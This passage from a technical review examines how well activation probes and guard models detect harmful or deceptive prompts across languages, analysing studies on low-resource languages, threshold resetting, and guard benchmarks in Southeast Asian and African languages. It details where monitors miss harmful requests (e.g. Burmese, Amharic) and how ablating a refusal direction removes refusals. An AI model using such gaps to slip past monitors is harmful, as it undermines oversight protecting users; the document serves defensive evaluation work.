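Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from ten high-resource languages, including English, and used it to score prompts in 23 languages. The models refused harmful prompts only half as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, but AUROC fell much less. It stayed above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 in all, including some in which the model seldom refused. Qwen refused only 22.9% of harmful prompts in Swahili and 4.4% in Amharic, so even a mediocre probe could catch many requests that the model answers.

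The direction also affects what the models do. Removing it from the activations in a middle layer cut refusals of harmful prompts in high-resource languages almost to zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama. Adding it raised refusals in low-resource languages, but they peaked at a larger dose than refusals in high-resource languages did. A score shift may explain this difference. In all three models, harmful prompts had lower average scores in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

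The paper's title, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, overstates its evidence. In the text, Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures, but a partial loss still might. Under the two-normal model, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 83% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.85 catches about 19%. A probe can therefore do far better than guessing in another language and still miss many more harmful prompts than it does in English.

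### Resetting the threshold with a few examples

For each low-resource language, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a few labelled prompts. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They tried using 0 to 64 harmful prompts and an equal number of harmless ones. With no prompts, they kept the threshold from the high-resource languages. That threshold often fit poorly, especially in Qwen and Llama, and using one or two examples of each kind often improved F1. With so few examples, keeping the high-resource direction and moving the threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction in the target language.

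A slightly larger classifier did better. The researchers computed a direction in each of the ten high-resource languages, reduced these to ten main axes and fitted a logistic regression to a prompt's position on them. The classifier's F1 averaged 0.895 in Gemma, 0.815 in Qwen and 0.720 in Llama across the six low-resource languages and all the budgets. The test set has 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language, so a monitor that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.70, barely below the average for Llama.

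Llama was also the exception when the researchers added examples from one low-resource language and tested the classifier in another. F1 hardly changed in Gemma (0.912 in the same language, 0.908 in others) and fell moderately in Qwen (0.843 to 0.792), but dropped from 0.804 to 0.628 in Llama. They found no stable pattern by language family or script. A developer who has Swahili examples therefore can't assume they can be used to set a good threshold for Yoruba, even though both are Niger-Congo languages.

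The researchers then let the classifier control refusals. If it judged a prompt harmful, they added the harmfulness direction to the activations; otherwise, they removed it. The table gives the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts, in percentage points, averaged over the low-resource languages. The last column gives the classifier's recall with 32 local examples of each kind, derived from the paper's breakdown of its decisions.

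| Model | Unmodified | Classifier from high-resource data | With 32 local examples of each kind | Recall of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 | 67.9% |

Without local examples, the intervention made Llama worse. With them, the three models refused an average of 67.2% of harmful prompts, up from 43.9%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

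These refusal rates understate how well the classifier could work as a monitor, because Qwen often answered even after the researchers added the direction. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts, but Qwen still answered more than half of all harmful prompts. A monitor that blocks the request or alerts a person wouldn't depend on Qwen refusing.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

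All of these results depend on which harmless prompts the probe must distinguish from the harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and most of their harmful ones from collections such as AdvBench, which contains blunt requests for dangerous help. Prompts like Alpaca's are easy negatives because a probe can separate them from harmful prompts by topic or vocabulary, without detecting what the user wants to do. Prompt length also helps to separate them, and Balani and Panda got an AUROC of 0.688 on AdvBench and Alpaca using only the number of tokens.

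Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on harmful prompts from MultiJail and from IndoSafety, a benchmark in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. Gemma's best classifiers reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) of 0.933 on MultiJail and 0.902 on IndoSafety. Neither benchmark has matching harmless prompts, so the researchers again used Alpaca's. Most of the remaining errors on IndoSafety were on prompts about privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots. As the researchers note, these prompts are worded less directly than requests for weapons, so a probe that relied partly on vocabulary would make the same errors.

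Balani and Panda tested the problem directly. Their hard negatives were harmless prompts with alarming words, like "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. These came from XSTest, a dataset for finding models that refuse too much. They trained one English probe on AdvBench and Alpaca and another on XSTest, each with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. They then translated the prompts into nine other languages with NLLB-200, applied both probes, and assigned the languages to resource tiers based on NLLB-200's training data. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

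| Language | Tier | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
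| Hindi | medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

With easy negatives, the probes work almost as well in Swahili as in English, which is consistent with Aziz and colleagues' results. With hard negatives, AUROC falls by about 0.2 in Telugu and Swahili and by about 0.4 in Amharic, and the drops are close in size across the two models. The 95% interval for Qwen's AUROC in Amharic is 0.50 to 0.60, so the probe may be no better than guessing there.

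Under the two-normal model, a threshold that flags 1% of the hard negatives would catch about 87% of harmful prompts in French, 11% in Swahili and 2% in Amharic. The probe separates harmful prompts from hard negatives less well in Swahili and Amharic, so a new threshold couldn't bring it up to its French performance in those languages.

Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages. They add that resetting a threshold can recover refusals even when the signal is weak, so the success of Aziz and colleagues' method doesn't show that the signal is intact.

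#### Could the translations explain the drop?

NLLB-200 translates less well into some languages than others, and a garbled prompt may no longer be recognisably harmful or harmless. To measure translation quality, Balani and Panda translated the XSTest prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters two texts share. Amharic had the lowest score, 55.5 out of 100. Across the nine languages, those with lower scores tended to have larger drops in AUROC (a correlation of −0.75 in Qwen), but without Amharic the correlation was −0.46 and no longer statistically significant.

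Three languages had almost the same chrF score, between 67 and 69, but very different drops in Qwen: 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The resource tier still predicted the drop after the researchers adjusted for chrF, with partial correlations of about 0.70 in both models. This is good evidence that garbled text is not the only cause of the drops.

The back-translation control is weaker evidence about double meanings. If the translator renders "kill" in the Python question with a verb that applies only to living things, the Swahili prompt becomes strange or violent but keeps the label "harmless". The verb translates back to "kill", so chrF does not penalize the mistake. If the translator correctly chooses a verb that means "stop", the prompt becomes an easy negative because it no longer contains an alarming word, and its chrF score falls. The control can therefore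 miss the errors that matter most for XSTest. Balani and Panda report no check by speakers of the languages.

The resource tiers don't remove this doubt either. They reflect how much data the translation model, NLLB-200, had for each language, so it probably translates low-tier languages less well. If a relationship between tier and AUROC remains after adjusting for chrF, it could partly come from translation errors that chrF can't detect.

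A rough calculation suggests that such errors would have to affect about 38% of the harmless prompts in Swahili and 87% in Amharic to lower Qwen's AUROC to the observed values. This assumes that each error makes a harmless prompt indistinguishable from harmful ones, and that the remaining prompts are as separable as in Arabic, where AUROC is 0.961. Many XSTest prompts don't depend on a double meaning. Some, for instance, ask about violent events in history. Lost double meanings might therefore explain part of the drop in Swahili, but they are unlikely to explain most of the drop in Amharic.

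#### How tokenizers split words

Balani and Panda also considered the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces, called tokens, that a model processes. A tokenizer built mostly from English text keeps common English words whole and breaks words in other scripts into many small pieces. The researchers measured this as fertility, the average number of tokens in the translated prompts for each word of the English original. In Qwen, fertility ranged from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu, with Amharic at 5.16.

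Fragmented words could weaken a probe because the activation at the last token has to summarise a longer sequence of less meaningful pieces. Languages with higher fertility tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was statistically significant only in Aya (0.72), not in Qwen (0.59). The effect of resource tier was no longer significant in either model after adjusting for chrF and fertility, and the effect of fertility was not significant after adjusting for chrF and tier. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects of tier, chrF and fertility, which are related.

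Fertility can't be the only cause of the drop in AUROC. Qwen's tokenizer uses slightly more tokens for Hindi than for Amharic, but AUROC fell by 0.069 in Hindi and 0.416 in Amharic. Balani and Panda treat fertility as a correlate and suggest testing whether added vocabulary for languages such as Telugu improves the probes, but they haven't run that experiment.

#### Limits of the comparison

Balani and Panda mistakenly describe the 200 XSTest prompts in their harmful group as "safe requests" written to resemble unsafe ones, which would make all 450 prompts harmless. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that contrast with them. These counts match the sizes of their two groups, so the labels in the experiment are probably right.

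The confidence interval for Telugu in Qwen also looks too wide. With 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, a 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.79 should be at most about 0.11 wide, but this one runs from 0.67 to 0.90, about twice that. The paper doesn't explain why, so the Telugu result deserves less weight than the Swahili one.

A larger problem is that the easy and hard results come from different probes. The easy and hard sets differ in their harmful prompts as well as their harmless ones, and the researchers trained a separate probe on each set. They used layer 13 in Qwen and layer 3 in Aya for the easy probe, and layer 23 in Qwen and layer 20 in Aya for the hard one. The results therefore don't show how Aziz and colleagues' direction would score XSTest prompts in Swahili.

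The choice of layer could greatly affect how well the hard probe transfers to Swahili. The probe is nearly perfect in English at its best layer, so a small difference in English AUROC may have determined that choice, and another layer could transfer much better. The refusal direction in Bashkir and Tajik also resembled the English one more closely at some layers than at others.

The researchers also didn't train a probe on hard negatives in Swahili or Amharic. If such a probe worked, it would show that the model holds the information in a form that an English probe can't read, and training data in those languages would solve the problem. If it failed at every layer, the case for a degraded representation would be much stronger. For now, the low AUROC shows that English probes transfer badly to these prompts, but not whether the model fails to represent their harmfulness.

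### How both results can be true

The two sets of results are consistent if the harmfulness direction combines information about wording and intent. As a made-up example, suppose activations have only two numbers, one for alarming words and one for a harmful purpose. Harmful English prompts are at (1, 1) and plainly harmless ones are at (0, 0), so the harmfulness direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, 0.71). A hard negative has alarming words but no harmful purpose, so it is at (1, 0). If activations for Swahili prompts reflect the alarming words but not the harmful purpose, a harmful Swahili prompt with alarming words is also at (1, 0).

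| Prompt | English activation | English score | Swahili activation | Swahili score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 1) | 1.41 | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| Hard negative | (1, 0) | 0.71 | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| Plainly harmless | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

A threshold of 1 works perfectly in English and misses every harmful prompt in Swahili. A developer who compares harmful prompts only with plainly harmless ones will see that the Swahili scores have shifted but still separate the two groups perfectly, and will lower the threshold to 0.5. The monitor then catches every harmful prompt in Swahili but also flags every hard negative. Aziz and colleagues' observations and Balani and Panda's both hold in this example, and the developer's test can't reveal the new false positives because it contains no hard negatives.

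Real activations are less extreme. A probe with an AUROC of 0.79 on Swahili hard negatives retains some information about purpose, if the translations are accurate. In Amharic, the probe may retain almost none.

How much this matters depends on who uses the system. Most requests are plainly harmless, so results on easy negatives are a reasonable guide to total false alarms. Hard negatives tend to come from people with good reasons to discuss dangerous subjects, such as nurses, teachers and security staff. These people get more false alarms even in English. The main probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, although its training data included such questions. Balani and Panda's results suggest that the 6.7% figure could be much higher for speakers of Swahili or Amharic, and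 a test on ordinary prompts would not show it.

### Probes for deception and high-stakes conversations

Developers also build probes to detect other things, such as whether an answer is correct or whether the model is lying. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on English lies and applied it to Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, with an AUROC of 1.0 in each.

In the experiment, Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, questions about capital cities. For each question, he collected an honest answer and one given after he told the model to play along with a fiction in which a false answer was true. This instruction made the second prompt longer, so he repeated the test with meaningless filler in the honest prompts. The filler raised their average length from 42.8 to 72.9 tokens, the same as the fiction prompts, and the AUROC stayed at 1.0.

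This test is very easy because the prompt told the model to lie, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction to role-play. Matching the lengths with filler doesn't remove that cue, because the filler isn't an instruction. Nyoma also trained probes on the role-play format and tested them on a bluffing game in the same model, and vice versa. The average AUROC was 0.873, but he didn't test a change of format and a change of language together. Adding the deception direction to honest runs produced no coherent lies in eight attempts, so the evidence that the model uses what the probe reads is weaker than it is for the harmfulness direction.

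All four languages Nyoma tested are high-resource by their share of Common Crawl. Balani and Panda's probes also scored close to 1.0 in French and Spanish with easy negatives, but those scores didn't predict their performance on hard negatives in Swahili. Nyoma's result is therefore weak evidence about deception in low-resource languages.

Wiryadi used more varied material in a project for BlueDot's January 2026 AI safety course. He took probes that detect high-stakes conversations and, without retraining them, tested them on Indonesian translations of their test sets. Their average AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 in Gemma 3 12B. The probes weren't perfect in English, so a larger loss could have shown up. But Indonesian is also in the high tier by Common Crawl share.

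### Probes in production

Companies already use probes to detect misuse, but two detailed accounts of such probes report no results for languages other than English. Kramár and colleagues measured probe errors for Gemini on nine test sets, which cover short prompts, long prompts, multi-turn conversations and attempts to get around the monitor, but none of the sets tests a change of language.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for Beam, a Reflection AI model. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from sessions in which the model worked as an agent. At a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text instead of the activations.

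In their results, the probe's false-positive rate at a fixed threshold varied with the source of the data, with no reported change of language. The probe flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in a public collection of coding work, 2.5% of those the company had generated with its own automated attacker, and 6.9% of those from deployment. The source of the training data also mattered. On sessions from deployment and outside vendors, a probe trained only on the generated sessions scored 0.698, compared with 0.836 for one trained on a mixture of all three, on a version of AUROC that counts only false-positive rates up to 10%. Prompts in Swahili or Amharic would be another new source of data, so the probe's performance could change on them too.

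Alfano and colleagues set separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's own assistance because harmless examples of the two score differently. Aziz and colleagues found that harmless examples also score differently across languages, but neither account of a production probe describes a separate threshold for each language.

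## Guard models that screen prompts and answers

A guard model needs only text, so developers can put one in front of a commercial model whose activations they can't read. Most guards flag text when their score passes 0.5, whatever the language. At this default threshold, ShieldGemma 9B misses more than nine in ten harmful prompts in Burmese. With a lower threshold, it would catch several times as many as it does now. Other guards separate harmful from harmless text so poorly in Burmese or Tamil that a new threshold would help little.

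### Where language enters

Meta's Llama Guard, like ShieldGemma, computes its score from the probabilities of two answers, in its case "safe" and "unsafe". Some smaller guards have an output layer that gives the probability of harm directly.

The language of the text affects a guard's score partly because the pretrained language model it was built on may have been trained on little Burmese text, for example. The score also depends on which languages the developer used for safety training, when the guard learns what to flag. The policy may be in English while the conversation is in another language. Many developers never choose a threshold for any language and leave it at 0.5, where "safe" and "unsafe" are equally probable.

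### A test in seven Southeast Asian languages

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, compared guards in English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Their benchmark has three parts:

- The general set has 600 prompts with answers from three English benchmarks. Speakers of each language corrected machine translations of them.
- For the in-the-wild set, native speakers wrote clearly safe and clearly harmful prompts about local places, festivals and public figures, in their own language and in English.
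- The content-generation set starts from things people should not do in each country, such as breaking the customs of alms-giving in Myanmar. Templates turn these into requests for instructions or for posts that encourage the behaviour. Four annotators labelled each request, and those without a clear majority became "sensitive", which counts as harmless when a guard screens prompts.

The "AUC" in this study is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), not AUROC. Like AUROC, it doesn't depend on a threshold, but random guessing scores the share of harmful cases instead of 0.5. The published false-positive rates imply that this share is 58% for the general prompts, 50% for the in-the-wild prompts and about 22% for the content-generation prompts.

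On average, AUPRC for prompts was 5 to 6 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English on each of the three sets. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores.

Comparisons between the sets are less reliable because the AUPRC expected from guessing is about 36 points lower on the content-generation prompts than on the general ones. The guards' AUPRC fell by about the same amount, though Tasawong and colleagues attribute this to the guards' poor knowledge of local norms. In Myanmar, only about 8 of the 215 content-generation prompts count as harmful, so ShieldGemma 9B's AUPRC of 4.5 in Burmese is hardly above the 3.7 expected from guessing, and a few prompts could change it. The content-generation prompts do seem harder for some guards. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 0.3% of harmless in-the-wild prompts in the local languages and 8.5% of harmless content-generation prompts, even with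 the sensitive ones removed.

### ShieldGemma 9B and the default threshold

ShieldGemma 9B ranks the in-the-wild prompts well, with an average AUPRC of 95.3 in the local languages, but its average F1 is only 48.5. The study doesn't list recall, but the other figures determine it. If *TP* is the number of harmful prompts flagged, *FP* the number of harmless prompts flagged and *H* the total number of harmful prompts, then

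F1 = 2*TP* / (*TP* + *FP* + *H*)

In Burmese, the guard's F1 is 15.8% and it flagged no harmless prompts. It must have caught 18 of the 210 harmful prompts, since 2 × 18 / (18 + 0 + 210) = 0.158. The last two columns of the table come from the same calculation.

| Language | F1 | AUPRC | False positives | Recall | Recall on the English versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 56.2 | 99.1 | 0.0% | 39% | 55% |
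| Malay | 56.0 | 93.6 | 0.5% | 39% | 53% |
| Indonesian | 55.8 | 95.7 | 0.8% | 39% | 46% |
| Tagalog | 55.5 | 98.1 | 0.5% | 39% | 57% |
| Thai | 50.5 | 93.5 | 1.4% | 34% | 48% |
| Tamil | 49.8 | 95.3 | 0.5% | 33% | 63% |
| Burmese | 15.8 | 91.7 | 0.0% | 9% | 52% |

The threshold is too high even in English, where the guard misses nearly half of the harmful prompts. When Tasawong and colleagues varied the threshold for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold near 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. Harmful prompts receive even lower scores in the local languages, so the same threshold catches fewer of them.

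A new threshold wouldn't bring Burmese up to the English level. AUPRC is 91.7 for the Burmese prompts and 98.4 for their English versions. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, AUPRC and AUROC are nearly the same under the two-normal model, so AUPRC can stand in for AUROC when estimating recall. Under this model, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts would catch roughly 35% of the harmful ones in Burmese and 74% in English. The Burmese figure is about four times the present recall but less than half the English figure. These are rough estimates, because real guard scores are unlikely to follow the model closely.

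Lowering the threshold also helps only if the scores are spread out. Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model used as a guard without safety training, performed almost the same at every threshold tested. It flagged 44% of the harmless general prompts in English and 71% in Burmese, and moving the threshold would do little to reduce either figure.

### Guards that separate less well

Llama Guard 3 8B shows a loss of separation when it screens answers. On the general set, it flagged 7.4% of harmless answers in both English and Burmese. But its recall, again calculated from F1, fell from 73% in English to 44% in Burmese, and its AUPRC fell from 92.1 to 77.2. As in the invented example, a developer who checked only harmless Burmese answers would have missed the decline.

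In general, answers are also harder to screen than prompts, partly because guards use the prompt as a clue. Across the benchmark, Llama Guard 3 8B mislabeled more than 99% of pairs in which a safe prompt received a harmful answer.

OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the 600 general prompts in Burmese. Its AUPRC on them was 58.3, almost exactly the level of guessing, compared with 88.0 in English. It did slightly better on in-the-wild prompts in Burmese, with an AUPRC of 60.3 where guessing gives 50, but again flagged none of them. With scores this close to guessing, no threshold could make it a useful monitor in Burmese.

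In other cases, the guard flags too much. On general prompts, Llama Guard 4 12B's false-positive rate rose from 9% in English to 45% in Tamil, while the share of harmful prompts it caught rose only from 70% to 76%. Its AUPRC fell from 92.6 to 76.2. F1 fell less, from 79.4 to 73.1, because false positives lower F1 less when most of the test prompts are harmful. The older Llama Guard 3 8B had an AUPRC of 90.6 in Tamil, so a newer version of a guard can be worse in a particular language.

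### Qwen3Guard and SEA-Guard

Qwen3Guard and SEA-Guard catch many more harmful prompts in Burmese than ShieldGemma does, but they also flag many more of the harmless prompts in the general set. Qwen3Guard is a multilingual guard from Alibaba's Qwen team. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (*SEA-Guard*, 2026) trained SEA-Guard on 870,000 examples in each Southeast Asian language. Each cell below gives recall, calculated from F1, followed by the false-positive rate.

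| Language | ShieldGemma 9B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen3Guard 8B | SEA-Guard 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57% / 14% | 79% / 12% | 89% / 21% | 96% / 30% |
| Vietnamese | 48% / 11% | 74% / 12% | 89% / 25% | 92% / 25% |
| Indonesian | 48% / 9% | 73% / 12% | 88% / 28% | 93% / 31% |
| Malay | 45% / 10% | 70% / 13% | 87% / 29% | 94% / 30% |
| Thai | 48% / 9% | 71% / 12% | 86% / 24% | 92% / 29% |
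| Tagalog | 47% / 12% | 71% / 15% | 84% / 29% | 94% / 29% |
| Tamil | 41% / 10% | 69% / 11% | 80% / 24% | 90% / 30% |
| Burmese | 21% / 8% | 57% / 11% | 76% / 22% | 85% / 29% |

Some of the extra recall comes from flagging more text. The newer guards still score higher on AUPRC, which removes this advantage. In Burmese, AUPRC is 75.4 for ShieldGemma, 85.7 for Llama Guard 3, 88.7 for Qwen3Guard and 92.1 for SEA-Guard. The gap between English and Burmese also narrows, from 10.6 points for ShieldGemma to 3.8 for SEA-Guard.

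The high false-positive rates have more to do with the test prompts than with language. SEA-Guard 12B flagged 30% of harmless general prompts in English, about as many as in Burmese. On the in-the-wild prompts in local languages, it flagged 0.8% of harmless prompts on average. In Burmese, it flagged 1.9% of the harmless in-the-wild prompts and caught about 85% of the harmful ones. The false-positive rate rose to 49% on content-generation prompts, but many of those labeled harmless are sensitive prompts on which the annotators disagreed. A developer therefore can't predict SEA-Guard's false-positive rate without knowing what its users ask about.

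#### How the training data were made

Tasawong and colleagues used language models to write almost all of SEA-Guard's training data. One model turned a short brief, such as "sensitive prompts about religious food rules in Singapore", into detailed guidelines. Another wrote prompts in English and the local language from the viewpoints of different people, such as a foreign visitor or a local teenager. Four models answered the prompts.

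To label each text, a model reasoned about it ten times and chose one of five grades each time, from safe (0) through sensitive (0.5) to harmful (1). The harmfulness score is the average grade:

*h*(*x*) = Σ (severity of grade *c*) × (share of the ten runs that chose *c*)

Scores below 0.33 were labelled "safe", scores above 0.66 "harmful", and the rest "sensitive". For example, if six runs produced the grade worth 0.25 and four produced the grade worth 0.5, the average is 0.35 and the label is "sensitive".

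This method copies the labelling model's weaknesses into the new guard. Thirty-two native speakers reviewed 100 examples each and rated 8.2% of them poor in both writing and labels. Most of the poor examples were in Burmese, where the generator sometimes mixed in Thai and English and the labels were wrong. SEA-Guard's recall on general prompts is also lowest in Burmese.

The same team built SEA-Guard and the benchmark, and both focus on local customs and sensitive topics in the same countries. The in-the-wild results may therefore overstate SEA-Guard's performance. Its results on the general set are better evidence, because the team used no general safety data in training.

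### Policies and dialogues in African languages

Some guards apply a policy that the developer supplies with each text. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these guards work in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu.

The dialogues are based on questions that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written to test AI systems. GPT-5 received each question with its country and topic, and wrote a policy of five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond. Two other models then wrote a dialogue in which the assistant follows the rules and another in which it breaks at least one of them.

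Google Translate produced the versions in African languages. The researchers scored the translations automatically and kept a pair only if both the policy and the dialogue scored above 70%. They chose that cutoff by having four native speakers check 20 pairs each, in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. The final test has 2,307 dialogues in the ten languages.

The table gives F1 for the eight guards and, for comparison, two general-purpose models.

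| Model | All English | African-language dialogue, English policy | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
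| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Only DynaGuard and the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard are designed to follow a policy supplied at run time. The other five guards were trained on fixed categories of harm, so an answer that breaks a local rule may fall outside those categories. This probably explains some of their low scores in English, and it makes these guards a poor measure of the effect of language.

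Translating the dialogue alone lowered F1 for every model except PolyGuard. Translating the policy as well lowered F1 by 7 points in the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and by 30 in the larger one, but raised it by 8 in DynaGuard. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that safety training adapted the larger model too narrowly to English, but the ordinary gpt-oss-120b also lost 16 points, so safety training can't be the whole explanation. They didn't test an African-language policy with an English dialogue, which would have isolated the effect of translating the policy.

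Translation errors may explain some of the loss. Before filtering, the translated dialogues had average quality scores above 92% in all ten languages, while the translated policies averaged 43% in Igbo and 54% in Yoruba. The filter removed the worst policy translations, but the rest may contain more errors than the dialogues.

F1 also doesn't distinguish missed violations from false alarms. Abdullahi and colleagues report that CultureGuard misses more violations in English than in the African languages. Its F1 is still about 20 points lower when everything is in the African language, so its precision must be lower there, meaning it raises more false alarms. If half the dialogues break the policy, as their construction implies, a guard that flagged every dialogue would have an F1 of 67, the same as CultureGuard's. Without AUROC or false-positive rates for each language, it isn't clear whether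 a higher threshold would help.

Error rates vary considerably by language. With the policy in English, a selection of models misclassified 19% of dialogues in Swahili and 41% in Ewe. With both the policy and the dialogues translated, the error rates were 24% in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The test has only 74 dialogues in Luganda and 39 in Nyanja, so those two rates are uncertain.

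A guard's policy can also include an instruction to consider local norms, but this helps only if the model has learned them. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, such an instruction raised AUPRC on content-generation prompts in local languages by 7.3 points for Gemma-SEA-LION, a model with extensive training on Southeast Asian text. It lowered AUPRC by 2.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.5 for GPT-4o.

### Training on a few languages or on the target languages

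A guard doesn't always need safety training in a language to work in it. PolyGuard's training data cover 17 languages, and Thai is the only one from Southeast Asia. On the general prompts, its larger Qwen-based version had an AUPRC of 87.7 in Thai, but scored higher in two languages missing from that data, Indonesian (90.7) and Vietnamese (89.6). The pretrained model probably matters more than which languages the safety training covers. The smallest version, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 56.7 in Burmese, slightly below guessing, while the larger one reached 78.4 after similar safety training.

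#### CREST

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to choose training languages so that safety training would carry over to as many others as possible. They started from XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in 100 languages, and proceeded as follows:

1. Translate the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages.
2. Run each translated prompt through XLM-R and average the activations over its tokens, which gives one vector *e*(*x*, *L*) for prompt *x* in language *L*.
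3. Average these vectors over the *n* prompts to get one point for each language, *c*(*L*) = (1/*n*) Σ *e*(*x*, *L*).
4. Sort the 100 points into eight clusters with *k*-means, which looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between the points and the centres of their clusters.
5. Choose one or two languages with plenty of data from each cluster, 13 in total, and translate an English safety dataset of 30,000 examples into them.
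6. Train XLM-R with an added output layer on all 13 languages, and use the resulting guard in the other 87 without further training.

The method assumes that languages with nearby points share enough of XLM-R's internal representation for safety training to transfer between them. If so, a developer would need training data in only 13 languages, which would save most of the cost of translation. But a language's position depends on everything that affects its average activation, including script and vocabulary. Two languages could be close together because they have similar scripts or vocabulary, even if XLM-R represents harmful intent well in only one of them.

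The reason for choosing eight clusters is also unclear. Bansal and Mishra write that inertia, the total squared distance that *k*-means tries to reduce, was highest with eight. But inertia is normally highest with one cluster and shrinks as clusters are added, so this can't have been the criterion as stated.

Bansal and Mishra report strong results in both high- and low-resource languages. In English, their larger model, with 560 million parameters, matches or beats the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. They chose 11 languages to test transfer: Afrikaans, Galician, Georgian, Hausa, Icelandic, Javanese, Marathi, Pashto, Sinhala, Slovenian and Thai. Swahili, which Aziz and colleagues put in their lowest tier, is among the 13 "high-resource" training languages, so good results in it would not be evidence of transfer to an unseen language.

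Another weakness of the tests is that three of the benchmarks, HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam-2K, contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on them in any language. The evidence for transfer to Hausa or Sinhala would be more convincing if it included false-positive rates on harmless prompts written by native speakers.

#### IndicGuard

In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a guard directly on the languages they wanted it to cover: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu, plus English. They took general harmful content and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety measures) from an English dataset, and culturally specific prompts from its Hindi part. They then used Google Translate to translate these into the other languages, giving about 25,000 training examples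 in each. The guard is a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

IndicGuard did better than CultureGuard in every language compared. The comparison favours IndicGuard because its training and test examples come from the same source and translation system. The cultural examples also started out in Hindi, so the Tamil and Malayalam versions may miss harms specific to speakers of those languages.

Bramhecha and colleagues also report that IndicGuard flagged none of the safe prompts in XSTest, the dataset from which Balani and Panda took their hard negatives. This would be impressive if IndicGuard also caught most of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but on its own it could equally come from a threshold that is too high. ShieldGemma also flagged no harmless in-the-wild prompts in Burmese, but it missed 91% of the harmful ones.

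The researchers found that the guard also works in six Indian languages outside its training data, including Dogri, Konkani and Sanskrit. These three are Indo-Aryan, like six of the ten Indian languages in the training data, and are commonly written in the same script as Hindi and Marathi. Transfer between close relatives fits the assumption behind CREST, but it is weak evidence about languages with no close relative in the training data.

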